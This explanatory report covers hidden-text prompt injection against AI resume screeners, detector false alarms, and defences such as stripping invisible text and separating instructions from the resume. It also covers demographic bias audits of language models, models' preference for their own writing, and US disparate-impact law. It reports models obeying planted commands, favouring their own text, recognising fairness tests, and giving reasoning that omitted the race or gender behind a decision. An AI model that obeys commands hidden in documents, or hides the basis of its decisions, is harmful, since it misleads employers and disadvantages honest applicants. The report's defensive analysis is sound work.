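The cascade detector's errors usually came from decorative text in the background colour, watermark fragments left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers. The comparison detector's model sometimes misidentified plainly visible text as hidden. An applicant can do nothing to prevent that error, and a recruiter who sees only the model's explanation might believe it.

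Two of PhantomLint's three false alarms occurred because the character-recognition software misread letters outside the English alphabet, and the third came from very small print. Resumes often contain foreign names of people, universities and employers, so this type of check could wrongly flag applicants with international backgrounds more often.

Software can also flag ordinary formatting as suspicious. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) found that columns and tables often set off warnings about the order of the text, though never high-confidence ones. Fonts from LaTeX, a typesetting system popular with scientists, set off warnings that the text in the file might not match the letters on the page. The researchers inspected 30 of the high-confidence font warnings and found all of them harmless. An applicant who typesets a resume in LaTeX could be wrongly flagged in the same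 way.

Barach also expects some applicants to be wrongly flagged more often than others, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates available to them. The prediction is reasonable, but Barach gives no data from real applicants to support it. An employer would need to compare rates of false flags across groups to test it, and large differences could raise a question of discrimination law.

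In all these cases, the file contains no attempt at manipulation. A harder case is an applicant whose file contains a hidden list of skills that somebody else added. Zhang and colleagues judged intent from the content of the text, so they would have counted a flag on this file as correct. Their 86.1% is therefore the share of flags that identified manipulative text, and the share that identified dishonest applicants could be lower. If one in ten of the applicants behind the 11,000 correct flags per million did not know about the text, 1,100 innocent people would be flagged in addition to the 1,780 whom the detector flagged wrongly.

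There is little evidence on how often this happens. Tianlong Chen suggested that some templates already contain hidden text but gave no figures. Chen also told Kingery that free templates for generating hidden prompts circulate online. People who look for those templates presumably know what they do, but someone who gets a copy from a friend may not.

Resume services do add hidden text, but in the documented example the user has to switch it on. Jacquet's *New Feature* announces an option in his company's resume builder that inserts invisible prompts and keywords. He describes what the option does and admits that the company was "not convinced it works yet". A user may still not know what the software wrote, including whether it credited her with skills she lacks. No documented case has surfaced of a service adding hidden text without telling its customer, although a ManpowerGroup executive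 has suggested that services or recruiters might do so.

Accessibility features are another plausible cause of false flags. A PDF can contain text meant only for screen readers, such as a description of a picture, and a scanned document can contain an invisible copy of its words to make it searchable. But Zhang and colleagues do not list such features among the common causes. The second stage of their detector may help, since a description of a photograph does not look much like an attempt to get a higher rating. A simpler detector that flagged all invisible text would be more likely to penalise applicants who made their resumes accessible.

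### Giving the model only visible text

An employer can make hidden text harmless without working out why it is there. If the software passes on only what a person could see, the model and the recruiter read the same resume, with any hidden skills and commands removed. Barach recommends this approach, and Mu and colleagues advise employers to strip out text that would not appear on the page. They also suggest keeping both the original file and the cleaned text, so that someone can later check what the software removed.

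Screening software can exclude hidden text by discarding passages that would be invisible, or by making an image of each page and reading the words from it. Both methods can lose legitimate text. PhantomLint's mistakes with unfamiliar letters and small print show what could go wrong when software reads resumes from images. If it misreads the name of a university, the applicant may lose credit for a degree. This harm is smaller than an accusation of cheating, and an employer can reduce it by showing applicants the extracted text and letting them correct it, as Microsoft does with the details its parser extracts.

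Barach's own system, ResumeShield, suggests that this approach is promising, but the evidence is still weak. In a simulation with 72 manipulated documents, every manipulation succeeded against an unprotected screener. Removing invisible text cut the success rate to 33.3%, and adding other filters cut it to 16.7%. The system flagged none of the 32 clean documents, but with so few, its true rate of wrong flags could be as high as about 9%. All the documents were synthetic and averaged only 462 characters. The first version of ResumeShield also does not handle PDFs.

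### Separating instructions from the resume

ResumeShield's main defence separates the resume from the employer's instructions. The software puts the applicant's text between reserved markers, removes any copies of those markers from the resume, and tells the model to treat everything between them as material to assess. This adds only about 55 tokens to the prompt. In Barach's tests, it reduced the attacks' success rate to zero even without filters.

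The success rate of zero follows from the design of the test. Barach used a simulated screener, a program that obeyed any command it recognised outside the markers and none inside them. A real language model might sometimes obey a command inside the markers, and Barach acknowledges that the true success rate would be above zero.

Barach nevertheless argues that the defences should rank the same way for real models, with separation ahead of filtering. The test doesn't establish that either. If a real model still obeyed 20% of the planted commands inside the markers, separation would do worse than the filters, which left 16.7%. Separation is easy enough to be worth using anyway, but it doesn't address hidden skills.

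### Training models to ignore planted commands

Mu and colleagues tested two defences on language models. The first, a single sentence in the prompt telling the model to reject anyone trying to cheat, varied greatly in its effect between models. On GPT-5 Mini at minimal reasoning effort, it cut the average attack success rate from about 95% to 32%. On the small distilled version of DeepSeek R1, it cut the rate only from 35% to 31%.

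The second defence was extra training. The researchers took 10,000 examples of ordinary requests with accompanying text and inserted an unrelated instruction into each text. They then trained a model to point out the inserted instruction and not act on it. None of the examples needed to be resumes, because the aim was to teach the model to recognise a misplaced instruction in any text.

The table shows how the model they trained performed on resumes. Acceptance means the model labelled an honest candidate a potential or strong match.

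| Defence | Attack success rate | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Sentence in the prompt | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

Together, the two defences prevented more than half of the successful manipulations. But they also cut the acceptance rate for honest candidates by 19.4 percentage points, so the model rejected about two in five of the honest candidates it would otherwise have accepted.

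When manipulation is rare, the harm to honest applicants far outweighs the benefit of either defence. If 100 of 10,000 applicants hide text, the combined defence would stop about 26 successful manipulations and reject about 1,900 additional honest applicants. Training alone would stop about 15 and reject about 1,000. Even if manipulation were ten times as common, either defence would reject several honest applicants for each manipulation it stopped.

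Some of those extra rejections may have been correct. Mu and colleagues counted them by comparing the model's labels with and without the defence, not with an independent judgement of who was qualified. An employer with a fixed number of interviews could also lower its threshold to fill them. That would offset the extra rejections if the defence had made the model equally stricter with everyone, but it would not help a good candidate whom the model now ranked below weaker ones. The study does not show which of these happened. An employer should therefore test how a warning about cheating changes the ratings of honest applicants before adding even one sentence of it to a prompt.

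### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most tests of defences use a fixed set of attacks. Defences do much worse in studies that let the attacker see how a defence responds and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defences this way and fully or substantially broke all of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two kinds of attack against a range of defences on one small model. The highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

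*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks meant to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that prevented all leaks was ordinary code that checked the model's answer before releasing it, which was tested against 15,000 attacks.

In general, developers should put their most important safeguards outside the model. This is harder in hiring than in the test with secrets, because code can search an answer for a password, but an undeserved rating of 85 looks the same as a deserved one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that defences limiting an AI agent's actions are of little use for a screener, which only produces text. Code could, however, check whether each qualification the model cites appears in the visible resume. That would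 catch some undeserved credit without relying on the model to resist manipulation.

A typical applicant cannot refine an attack repeatedly, as attackers in these studies can, but a commercial service could learn from the outcomes of many customers. Jacquet announced that the company is using its customers' experience to find out whether hidden text works.

SocialTalent calls detection a stopgap and argues that employers should decide on candidates in structured interviews, where every applicant answers the same questions and hidden text has no effect. This is good advice for the final decision, but it leaves the screening problem largely unsolved. An employer with 250 applicants and five interview slots still has to choose whom to interview, usually from their resumes.

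### What to do with a flagged resume

Outright rejection harms innocent applicants more than any other response. If 2% of applicants normally get an interview, rejecting everyone flagged by the cascade detector would make about 36 wrongly flagged people lose an interview in every million applications. That is few compared with the 11,000 correct flags, but the same people could lose interviews repeatedly, and the count excludes applicants who did not know their files contained hidden text. Some recruiters do reject applicants over hidden text. Entrepreneur describes a recruiter who turned down a technology consultant after discovering the consultant's hidden instructions.

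Removing hidden text and scoring the resume again does almost no harm to an innocent applicant. If the text was a decoration or part of a watermark, her score should hardly change. The main risk is that the software deletes something visible by mistake, so it should remove only text that a separate check of the page confirms is invisible. An applicant who hid true skills loses credit for them until she lists them openly.

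Applicants who hide text gain nothing from it when the software removes it, and they still get a fair assessment of their visible resume. One objection is that this lets cheats off without a penalty. A penalty would mainly serve to deter people who hope their text will go unnoticed. It might discourage some of them, but the employer would have to be confident that it was not punishing the wrong people.

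Rescoring also shows whether the hidden text made any difference. Barach advises employers to track how often flagged material changes a decision, which is more useful than a count of flags. Mintz recommends that employers regularly test their screening tools for manipulated outcomes and keep records. The two scores, the original file and the passage the software removed would make a good record of each case.

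Human review can correct many obvious mistakes, which is why Barach recommends sending flagged resumes to a person with the evidence attached. At two minutes each, the 12,800 flags from a million applications would take about 430 hours to review. A reviewer can quickly recognise a watermark or a flagged line that is actually visible, but can't tell from the file whether the applicant knew about a hidden list of skills, and may assume they did. A recruiter at the staffing firm System One said of hidden keywords, "Automatically it turns me off," and wondered what else such a candidate might hide. An employer could limit this effect by having someone outside the hiring decision review the flags and pass on only the cases that need an explanation.

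The remaining option is to ask the applicant. The Star reports that Taylor, a British recruiter, phoned a candidate about white text in his resume and got "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh". Taylor added that some managers admire the trick as original thinking while others consider it deceitful, so the consequences of an honest answer may depend on the manager. A dishonest applicant can also blame a template, and the employer often cannot disprove this.

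Asking is still valuable because an innocent applicant may not know that something is wrong with her file. Once she knows, she can send a clean copy and avoid the same flag at other employers. Asking need not take much of the employer's time. If the software first removes the hidden text and rescores every flagged resume, the employer needs to ask only applicants who still qualify for an interview. At an interview rate of 2%, that would be about 260 people in every million applications.

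## How fair is resume screening when nobody manipulates it?

Removing hidden text from a resume restores the rating it would otherwise have had, but that rating may still be unfair. Human recruiters in the United States contact applicants with distinctively Black names less often than equally qualified applicants with distinctively white ones. In simple tests, recent language models mostly show small gaps by race and gender or none. When they do favour a group in choosing whom to interview, they more often favour women or Black applicants. But in one study, adding details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in models that had shown almost none.

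### Audits of human recruiters

In an audit study, researchers send employers resumes of similar quality, randomly assign a trait such as race or gender, usually through the applicant's name, and compare the callbacks. Because the names are assigned at random, they are the only systematic difference between the groups. Real applicants differ in many other ways, so their success rates alone cannot isolate the effect of race or gender. The method has limits, since a name can suggest social class as well as race, and a callback does not always lead to a job offer.

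In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented resumes. Resumes with white-sounding names received callbacks about 9.7% of the time, compared with about 6.5% for those with Black-sounding names, a difference of about 50%.

For the largest American audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Relative to the overall contact rate, this gap is much smaller than the one in 2004, perhaps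 because very large employers are less biased.

The fifth of companies that discriminated most were responsible for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but this average hid discrimination at particular companies, because those that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

When discrimination varies between companies, an applicant whom one employer overlooks may do better at the next. If many employers screened with the same biased model and similar prompts, the same applicants could lose out at all of them. But software that is less biased than recruiters would be an improvement. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which automated screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with human recruiters.

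### Audits of language models

Researchers audit a language model by giving it the same resume under different names. They can do this thousands of times at little cost, and the model does not detect the duplicates if they arrive in separate requests.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for men in estimated pay, not in selection. The audit used twelve versions of each of 2,484 resumes, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini and a DeepSeek model, estimated a salary for each version. When considering the whole profile, all five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. Differences by race were less consistent.

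Besides names and pronouns, the male and female versions used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 resumes, the researchers varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns, using four models in two recruiter roles. The male-style descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Part of the gap therefore came from wording that an applicant of either gender could use.

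Roy and colleagues tested four newer open-weight models using American first names associated with five racial or ethnic groups. Three of the models showed no significant differences in score. The fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29 significant differences. It gave one orthopaedic surgeon's resume a median score of 78 with names associated with Hispanic men and 85 with names associated with South Asian women. A separate test of Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes found no significant difference overall in any of the four models.

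The best evidence on recent commercial models also shows little or no gap between demographic groups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The main gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Applicants with Black names were rated about 0.05 points higher, which could also be chance.

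These null results are more informative than most because the researchers checked what their tests could detect. They added artificial gaps to the triage data, and the tests reliably detected the larger ones. A larger follow-up on hiring rankings made it unlikely that Black applicants lost more than about 0.05 places on average. But the study used only 12 resumes for hiring, and names were the only sign of race or gender.

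Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated Kline and colleagues' design on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for each. The models decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. The table shows which group six of the models favoured and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
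| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black, 0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white applicants or men. Its racial gap was almost the same size as the one Kline and colleagues found among human recruiters. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black applicants, at 3.01 points. The two smallest gaps in the table, 0.18 and 0.37, could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

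Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias and then brought models closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they did not test the cause, and their evidence for the reversal comes from a single model from 2023.

Older studies found more worrying results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), these models preferred resumes with white-associated names in 85% of tests, and the bias was most extreme against Black men. The models preferred women's names in only 11% of tests. The 85% figure is the share of tests in which white-associated names had an advantage, not the size of that advantage. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) also points out that the measure does not directly capture how changing a resume affects the screening outcome.

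Gaebler and colleagues (2024) had language models assess applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate differences that favoured women and minority applicants. In a larger study of about 361,000 resumes, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that women received higher scores but Black men received lower ones. The differences were only about 1% to 2%.

### What happens when the prompt describes a real employer

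Most of these audits used short prompts with little information about the job. Gao and colleagues gave the employer's name, job title and location but no job description, and Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether more context would change the result. They gave the models real resumes with different names and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the added details were about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in their yes-or-no decisions. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 to 11 points.

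Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers removed a possible cause, the language about diversity in Meta's description.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the racial gap disappear in the test with Meta's details. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could pass a bias test and then create a gap by making the prompt more selective. A warning against discrimination would not reliably prevent this.

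The researchers had more success changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They found the directions in the activations that distinguished race and gender, and shifted each resume to a neutral midpoint along those directions. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test. But the method requires access to the model's activations, which an employer using a commercial service does not normally have.

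Even these prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the commercial models are no longer current. Vohra and Ravikiran found near-zero gaps in newer models, but their prompts contained no such company details, so the question remains open.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. In the same test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants and GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured Black applicants, which a single result for "AI" in general would have hidden.

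Results also depend on what the model is asked. Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men, while most models in the audit by Gao and colleagues recommended women for interview more often. These findings are compatible, since a model could favour women for interview and still estimate lower pay for them. The two audits also signalled gender differently, one through names alone and the other through names, pronouns and descriptions.

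A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, and the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the researchers asked the models what the comparison of names was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. A tie between identical applications is therefore weak evidence of how the model would rank real applicants. The researchers therefore also compared applicants of varying quality, balancing the names so that each group had equally strong applications. Almost none of the models' open-ended answers about this comparison identified a fairness test.

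The order in which an audit lists applicants can affect their rankings as much as race or gender. In the same study, applicants listed first gained about 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference in the rankings. Roy and colleagues found the opposite effect, with later positions favoured. If an audit always listed one group first, either effect could look like discrimination.

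A test can also show a false racial gap if the Black and white names are on different applications. This happened when Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions and tested a subset of applications. Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the gap shrank to about 0.01 points when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

### Why removing names is not enough

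Some employers and vendors, including Employ, remove names before a model assesses a resume. Other details can still reveal much the same information.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 versions of 100 anonymised resumes in Singapore, varying details such as languages, volunteering and hobbies. The models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details and favoured those associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Karvonen and Marks found bias in the opposite direction when they added college affiliations to anonymised American resumes, with models favouring applicants linked to historically Black colleges. Removing names may therefore reduce bias without eliminating it.

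*PopResume* (2026) argues that changing only the name has another drawback as a test, because it disrupts the normal relationship between a person's group and the rest of the resume. Suppose a screener marks down employment gaps, which are more common among women who have cared for children. It could treat identical resumes equally whatever the name and still reject more women. To find this, an employer would also have to compare men's and women's pass rates among its real applicants, and whether the difference is unlawful is a separate question.

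### Models prefer resumes written by models

Applicants can also gain an advantage without hiding anything, by having a language model write part of their resume. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 resumes that people had written before chatbots were common. Language models rewrote the summary at the top of each resume based on the rest of it, then compared their own version with the human one and chose the stronger.

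After adjusting for measures of writing quality, the researchers found that the larger models favored their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Better writing does not seem to explain all of this preference, since the three models that the researchers checked against human judges still chose their own summaries when the judges preferred the human ones.

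An applicant may not need to use the employer's model to gain this advantage. GPT-4o, for instance, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. The models generally preferred their own writing to human writing more strongly and consistently than they preferred it to other models' writing. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from a style that several models share.

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated pools of ten resumes competing for four interviews. Each pool contained two resumes from each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the screening model. Depending on the occupation, the version with the model's summary was 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The effect in a real product could be much smaller, because the models in the direct comparisons received only the two summaries and no job description,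 while a screener would normally also receive the applicant's experience and the employer's criteria.

Telling the models to ignore who had written the summary reduced the preference from 82% to 61% on GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% on Llama 3.3 70B. A majority vote with two much smaller models reduced it to 30% or less on all three models tested. But very small models may show little preference because they are poor judges, so an employer should check that the vote still picks good candidates.

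This advantage is a different problem from hidden text, because the recruiter can read every word and the applicant has deceived nobody. Like manipulation, though, it changes the rating without any change in the applicant's qualifications. Employers who penalise hidden text but ignore this preference would leave honest applicants who write their own resumes at a disadvantage.

### Recruiters may follow a biased recommendation

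Vendors often point out that a person makes the final decision, but this protects applicants only if that person is willing to disagree with the software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people, who had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three candidates to interview. The candidates were all men with resumes of similar quality, and the researchers used names and membership of student and cultural groups to signal race.

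Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendation or an unbiased one. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. HR Dive reports that their choices matched those of a moderately biased AI and were only slightly less biased than those of a severely biased one. Previous hiring experience did not appear to make a difference.

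Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies requiring human involvement do not adequately address this problem. The experiment supports that view for close decisions, but the candidates were similarly qualified, so participants had little reason to overrule the AI. A recruiter might disagree more readily if the software recommended someone who plainly lacked a required skill.

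The same reasoning applies to hidden text. A recruiter may well catch an unqualified applicant moved to the top by a hidden command. But if the command lifts one qualified applicant above another, the recruiter has no obvious reason to object and may accept the software's ranking.

Reading the model's explanation can help expose a hidden command, but it is less useful for detecting bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter would have to see the decisions on both versions of a resume to discover the bias.

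### Testing group and hidden text together

In a fairness audit, researchers change the name on a resume and compare the screener's verdicts on the two versions. An injection experiment uses the same method, but the researchers add a hidden command instead of changing the name. In both cases, a good screener should give the two versions the same verdict, because neither a name nor a hidden command is evidence that someone can do the job.

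Injection studies could get a fairer estimate of what hidden text does by borrowing a measure from audits of names and subtracting the verdicts that got worse from those that improved. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 24,024 pairs of applicants and found that it accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. They subtracted the second count from the first to get a gap of 2.1 percentage points. An attack success rate would count only the 953 changes in one direction, which gives 4.0%.

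A single experiment could test both treatments by using four versions of each resume. Each version would have a name from one of two groups, either with or without hidden text. The table uses invented interview rates to illustrate possible results.

| | Without hidden text | With hidden text | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Group B | 46% | 58% | 12 points |
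| Gap between groups | 4 points | 12 points | 8 points |

In this example, the model favours group A even without manipulation, and hidden text helps group A more. The last figure, 8 points, is the interaction, or how much the text changes the gap between groups. A name audit would measure only the 4-point gap without manipulation, and an injection experiment that ignored names would measure only the average effect of 16 points. Hidden text could also narrow the gap, and a command strong enough to get everyone an interview would eliminate it.

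The experiment would need many names and resumes, so that one unusual name could not determine the result. Like any test of hidden text, it would also need harmless control text and repeated runs. If each of the four cells had the same number of resumes, measuring the interaction between name and text as precisely as the average effect of the text would take about four times as many resumes.

Researchers could add a defence, such as a warning about cheating, as a third treatment. Mu and colleagues found that such a warning made a model reject many honest candidates, but they did not show whether it affected some groups more than others. An employer would need to know this before using the warning.

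No published study seems to have varied both applicants' demographic group and hidden text in resume screening. Roy and colleagues come closest, having tested names and planted instructions on the same four models, but in separate experiments. Nemotron-3-Ultra was the only model with significant differences between American names, and it also kept following planted instructions under a defence that worked on the others. With only four models, this may be a coincidence, and it does not show whether the instructions helped some groups more than others. The researchers call for future studies to test a screener's judgement of candidates and its resistance to manipulation under the same configuration.

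## When does a screening practice unlawfully disadvantage a protected group?

US employment law prohibits employers from treating otherwise identical applicants differently because of race or sex, which is what name audits are designed to detect. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also restricts practices that treat everyone alike but disadvantage people of a particular race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer may have to justify such a practice. Without a sufficient justification, the practice is unlawful because of its disparate impact.

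Rejecting every resume that contains hidden text would probably create too small a gap between groups to support a disparate impact claim. A screener that rewards hidden text could create a much larger gap, but only if the applicants who benefited came mostly from one group and interviews were scarce. The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases, which leaves them mainly to applicants and their lawyers.

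### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The doctrine began with Duke Power, an electricity company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Court held that Title VII prohibits "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment", whatever the employer's motive.

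In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), the Court extended the doctrine to decisions supervisors make by their own judgement. An employer therefore cannot avoid it just by having a recruiter choose from the software's ranking. Four justices added that a plaintiff must identify the specific practice responsible for a statistical gap.

A majority adopted that requirement in Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio (1989). Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had shown that most cannery workers were nonwhite, while most employees in other jobs were white. The Court held that these figures alone did not show that any hiring practice had caused the difference. It also eased the employer's burden. The company only had to produce evidence of a business reason, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

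Congress reversed the ruling on the employer's burden in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The resulting test has three steps, set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing the doctrine:

- The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
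- The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
- If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

The 1991 Act also allows a plaintiff to challenge a decision process as a whole if she can show that its parts cannot be analyzed separately. This could help an applicant whom a language model rejected in a single decision, since even the employer may not know how much each part of the resume contributed to it.

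The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the doctrine protects majority groups equally, though some scholars disagree. The recent AI screening models that showed gaps in interview decisions more often favoured women or Black applicants, so if the Office is right, men and white applicants could bring claims too.

### How large must the gap be?

Title VII does not set a minimum gap between groups' selection rates. The best-known test is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted these guidelines with three other federal agencies in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer interviews 10% of male applicants and 7% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the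 men's, which is below the threshold.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. If an employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, but one more interview for a woman would close the gap. Tests of statistical significance address this by estimating how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. A common test divides the gap between the two selection rates by its standard deviation:

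√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the overall selection rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. In Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977), the Supreme Court treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect. Chance produces a gap of two standard deviations or more about one time in 20.

With enough applicants, even a trivial gap in selection rates becomes statistically significant. The Uniform Guidelines therefore allow a gap that passes the four-fifths rule to count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. They also allow agencies to disregard a larger gap if it is based on small numbers.

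The four-fifths rule can miss real discrimination. In the audit by Kline and colleagues, large employers contacted about 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. The ratio is 0.92, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold, even though the gap is about seven standard deviations. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a much larger gap in 2004, with a ratio of 0.67, which fails the rule.

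### Rejecting every flagged resume

Suppose an employer automatically rejects every resume its detector flags, and the detector flags 1.29% of resumes from one group and 1.01% from another. Zhang and colleagues found these rates for resumes from Asia and North America. The figures are only an illustration, because a person's location is not the same as their national origin. The pass rates would be 98.71% and 98.99%, a ratio of 0.997.

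This policy could not break the four-fifths rule unless the detector flagged more than 20% of one group, even if it flagged nobody in the other. But a smaller gap could still be statistically significant if enough people applied.

| Applicants in each group | Expected flags in each group | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 and 10 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 129 and 101 | 1.9 |
| 50,000 | 645 and 505 | 4.2 |

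The gap reaches two standard deviations when each group has 11,000 to 12,000 applicants, which a large employer could easily receive in a year. Its practical effect would still be small. With 50,000 applicants in each group, the detector would reject 140 more people from one group than from the other. If 2% of applicants normally got an interview, the group with more rejections would lose about three more interviews than the other.

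A plaintiff could make the gap look larger by comparing rejection rates, since members of one group are 28% more likely to be rejected at this stage. But the Uniform Guidelines compare selection rates, and a court that wanted evidence of practical harm would probably find three interviews in 100,000 applications unimpressive.

If the detector created a substantial gap, the employer could not excuse it by later interviewing equal shares of both groups. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not protect an employer whose pass-or-fail test has a disparate impact.

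The employer could reasonably argue that honesty is relevant to the job, but this argument fails for applicants whom the detector flags by mistake. As an alternative that spares those applicants, the plaintiff could propose removing the hidden text and rescoring the resume. The employer might reply that rescoring deters cheating less. Whether that makes the alternative inadequate would depend on how much deterrence the employer could prove.

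### A screener that hidden text can fool

A screener that responds to hidden text can create a much larger gap. Suppose the 10,000 applicants competing for 500 interviews in the earlier example form two groups of 5,000. All 100 successful manipulators are in group A, and everyone else has an equal chance of getting one of the remaining 400 interviews. Group A's selection rate is 5.96% and group B's is 4.04%. The ratio is 0.68, which is below four-fifths, and the gap is more than four standard deviations.

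This case is extreme because it assumes that 2% of one group and nobody in the other manipulates the screener, and that every attempt succeeds. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which also changes the total number of manipulators.

| Change to the example | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96% | 4.04% | 0.68 |
| 75 manipulators in group A and 25 in group B | 5.48% | 4.52% | 0.82 |
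| Half of the attempts succeed | 5.48% | 4.52% | 0.83 |
| A fifth of the attempts succeed | 5.19% | 4.81% | 0.93 |
| 200 interviews | 2.99% | 1.01% | 0.34 |
| 2,000 interviews | 20.81% | 19.19% | 0.92 |
| 1.29% of group A and 1.01% of group B manipulate, all successfully | 5.13% | 4.87% | 0.95 |

If all 100 attempts succeed, the ratio falls below 0.8 only when at least 79 of the manipulators belong to the same group. If all the manipulators belong to group A but some fail, at least 59 must succeed for the ratio to fall below 0.8. The gap becomes statistically significant at about 45 successes, so between 45 and 58 the screener would pass the four-fifths rule despite a significant gap.

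The last row is closer to the available evidence on how group rates differ, but it still assumes that manipulation always works. Its gap is only about 0.6 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Zhang and colleagues compared applicants by region, education and occupation, not by race or sex, so larger differences between legally protected groups remain possible.

When interviews are scarce, the gap is larger but can be harder to prove. Suppose a job has five interviews and 250 applicants, split evenly between two groups. Even if all five went to the same group, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time. A plaintiff would usually have to combine data from many openings that used the same screener.

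### Whose conduct caused the gap?

An employer might argue that applicants caused the gap themselves by choosing whether to hide text. The strength of this argument depends on who is suing.

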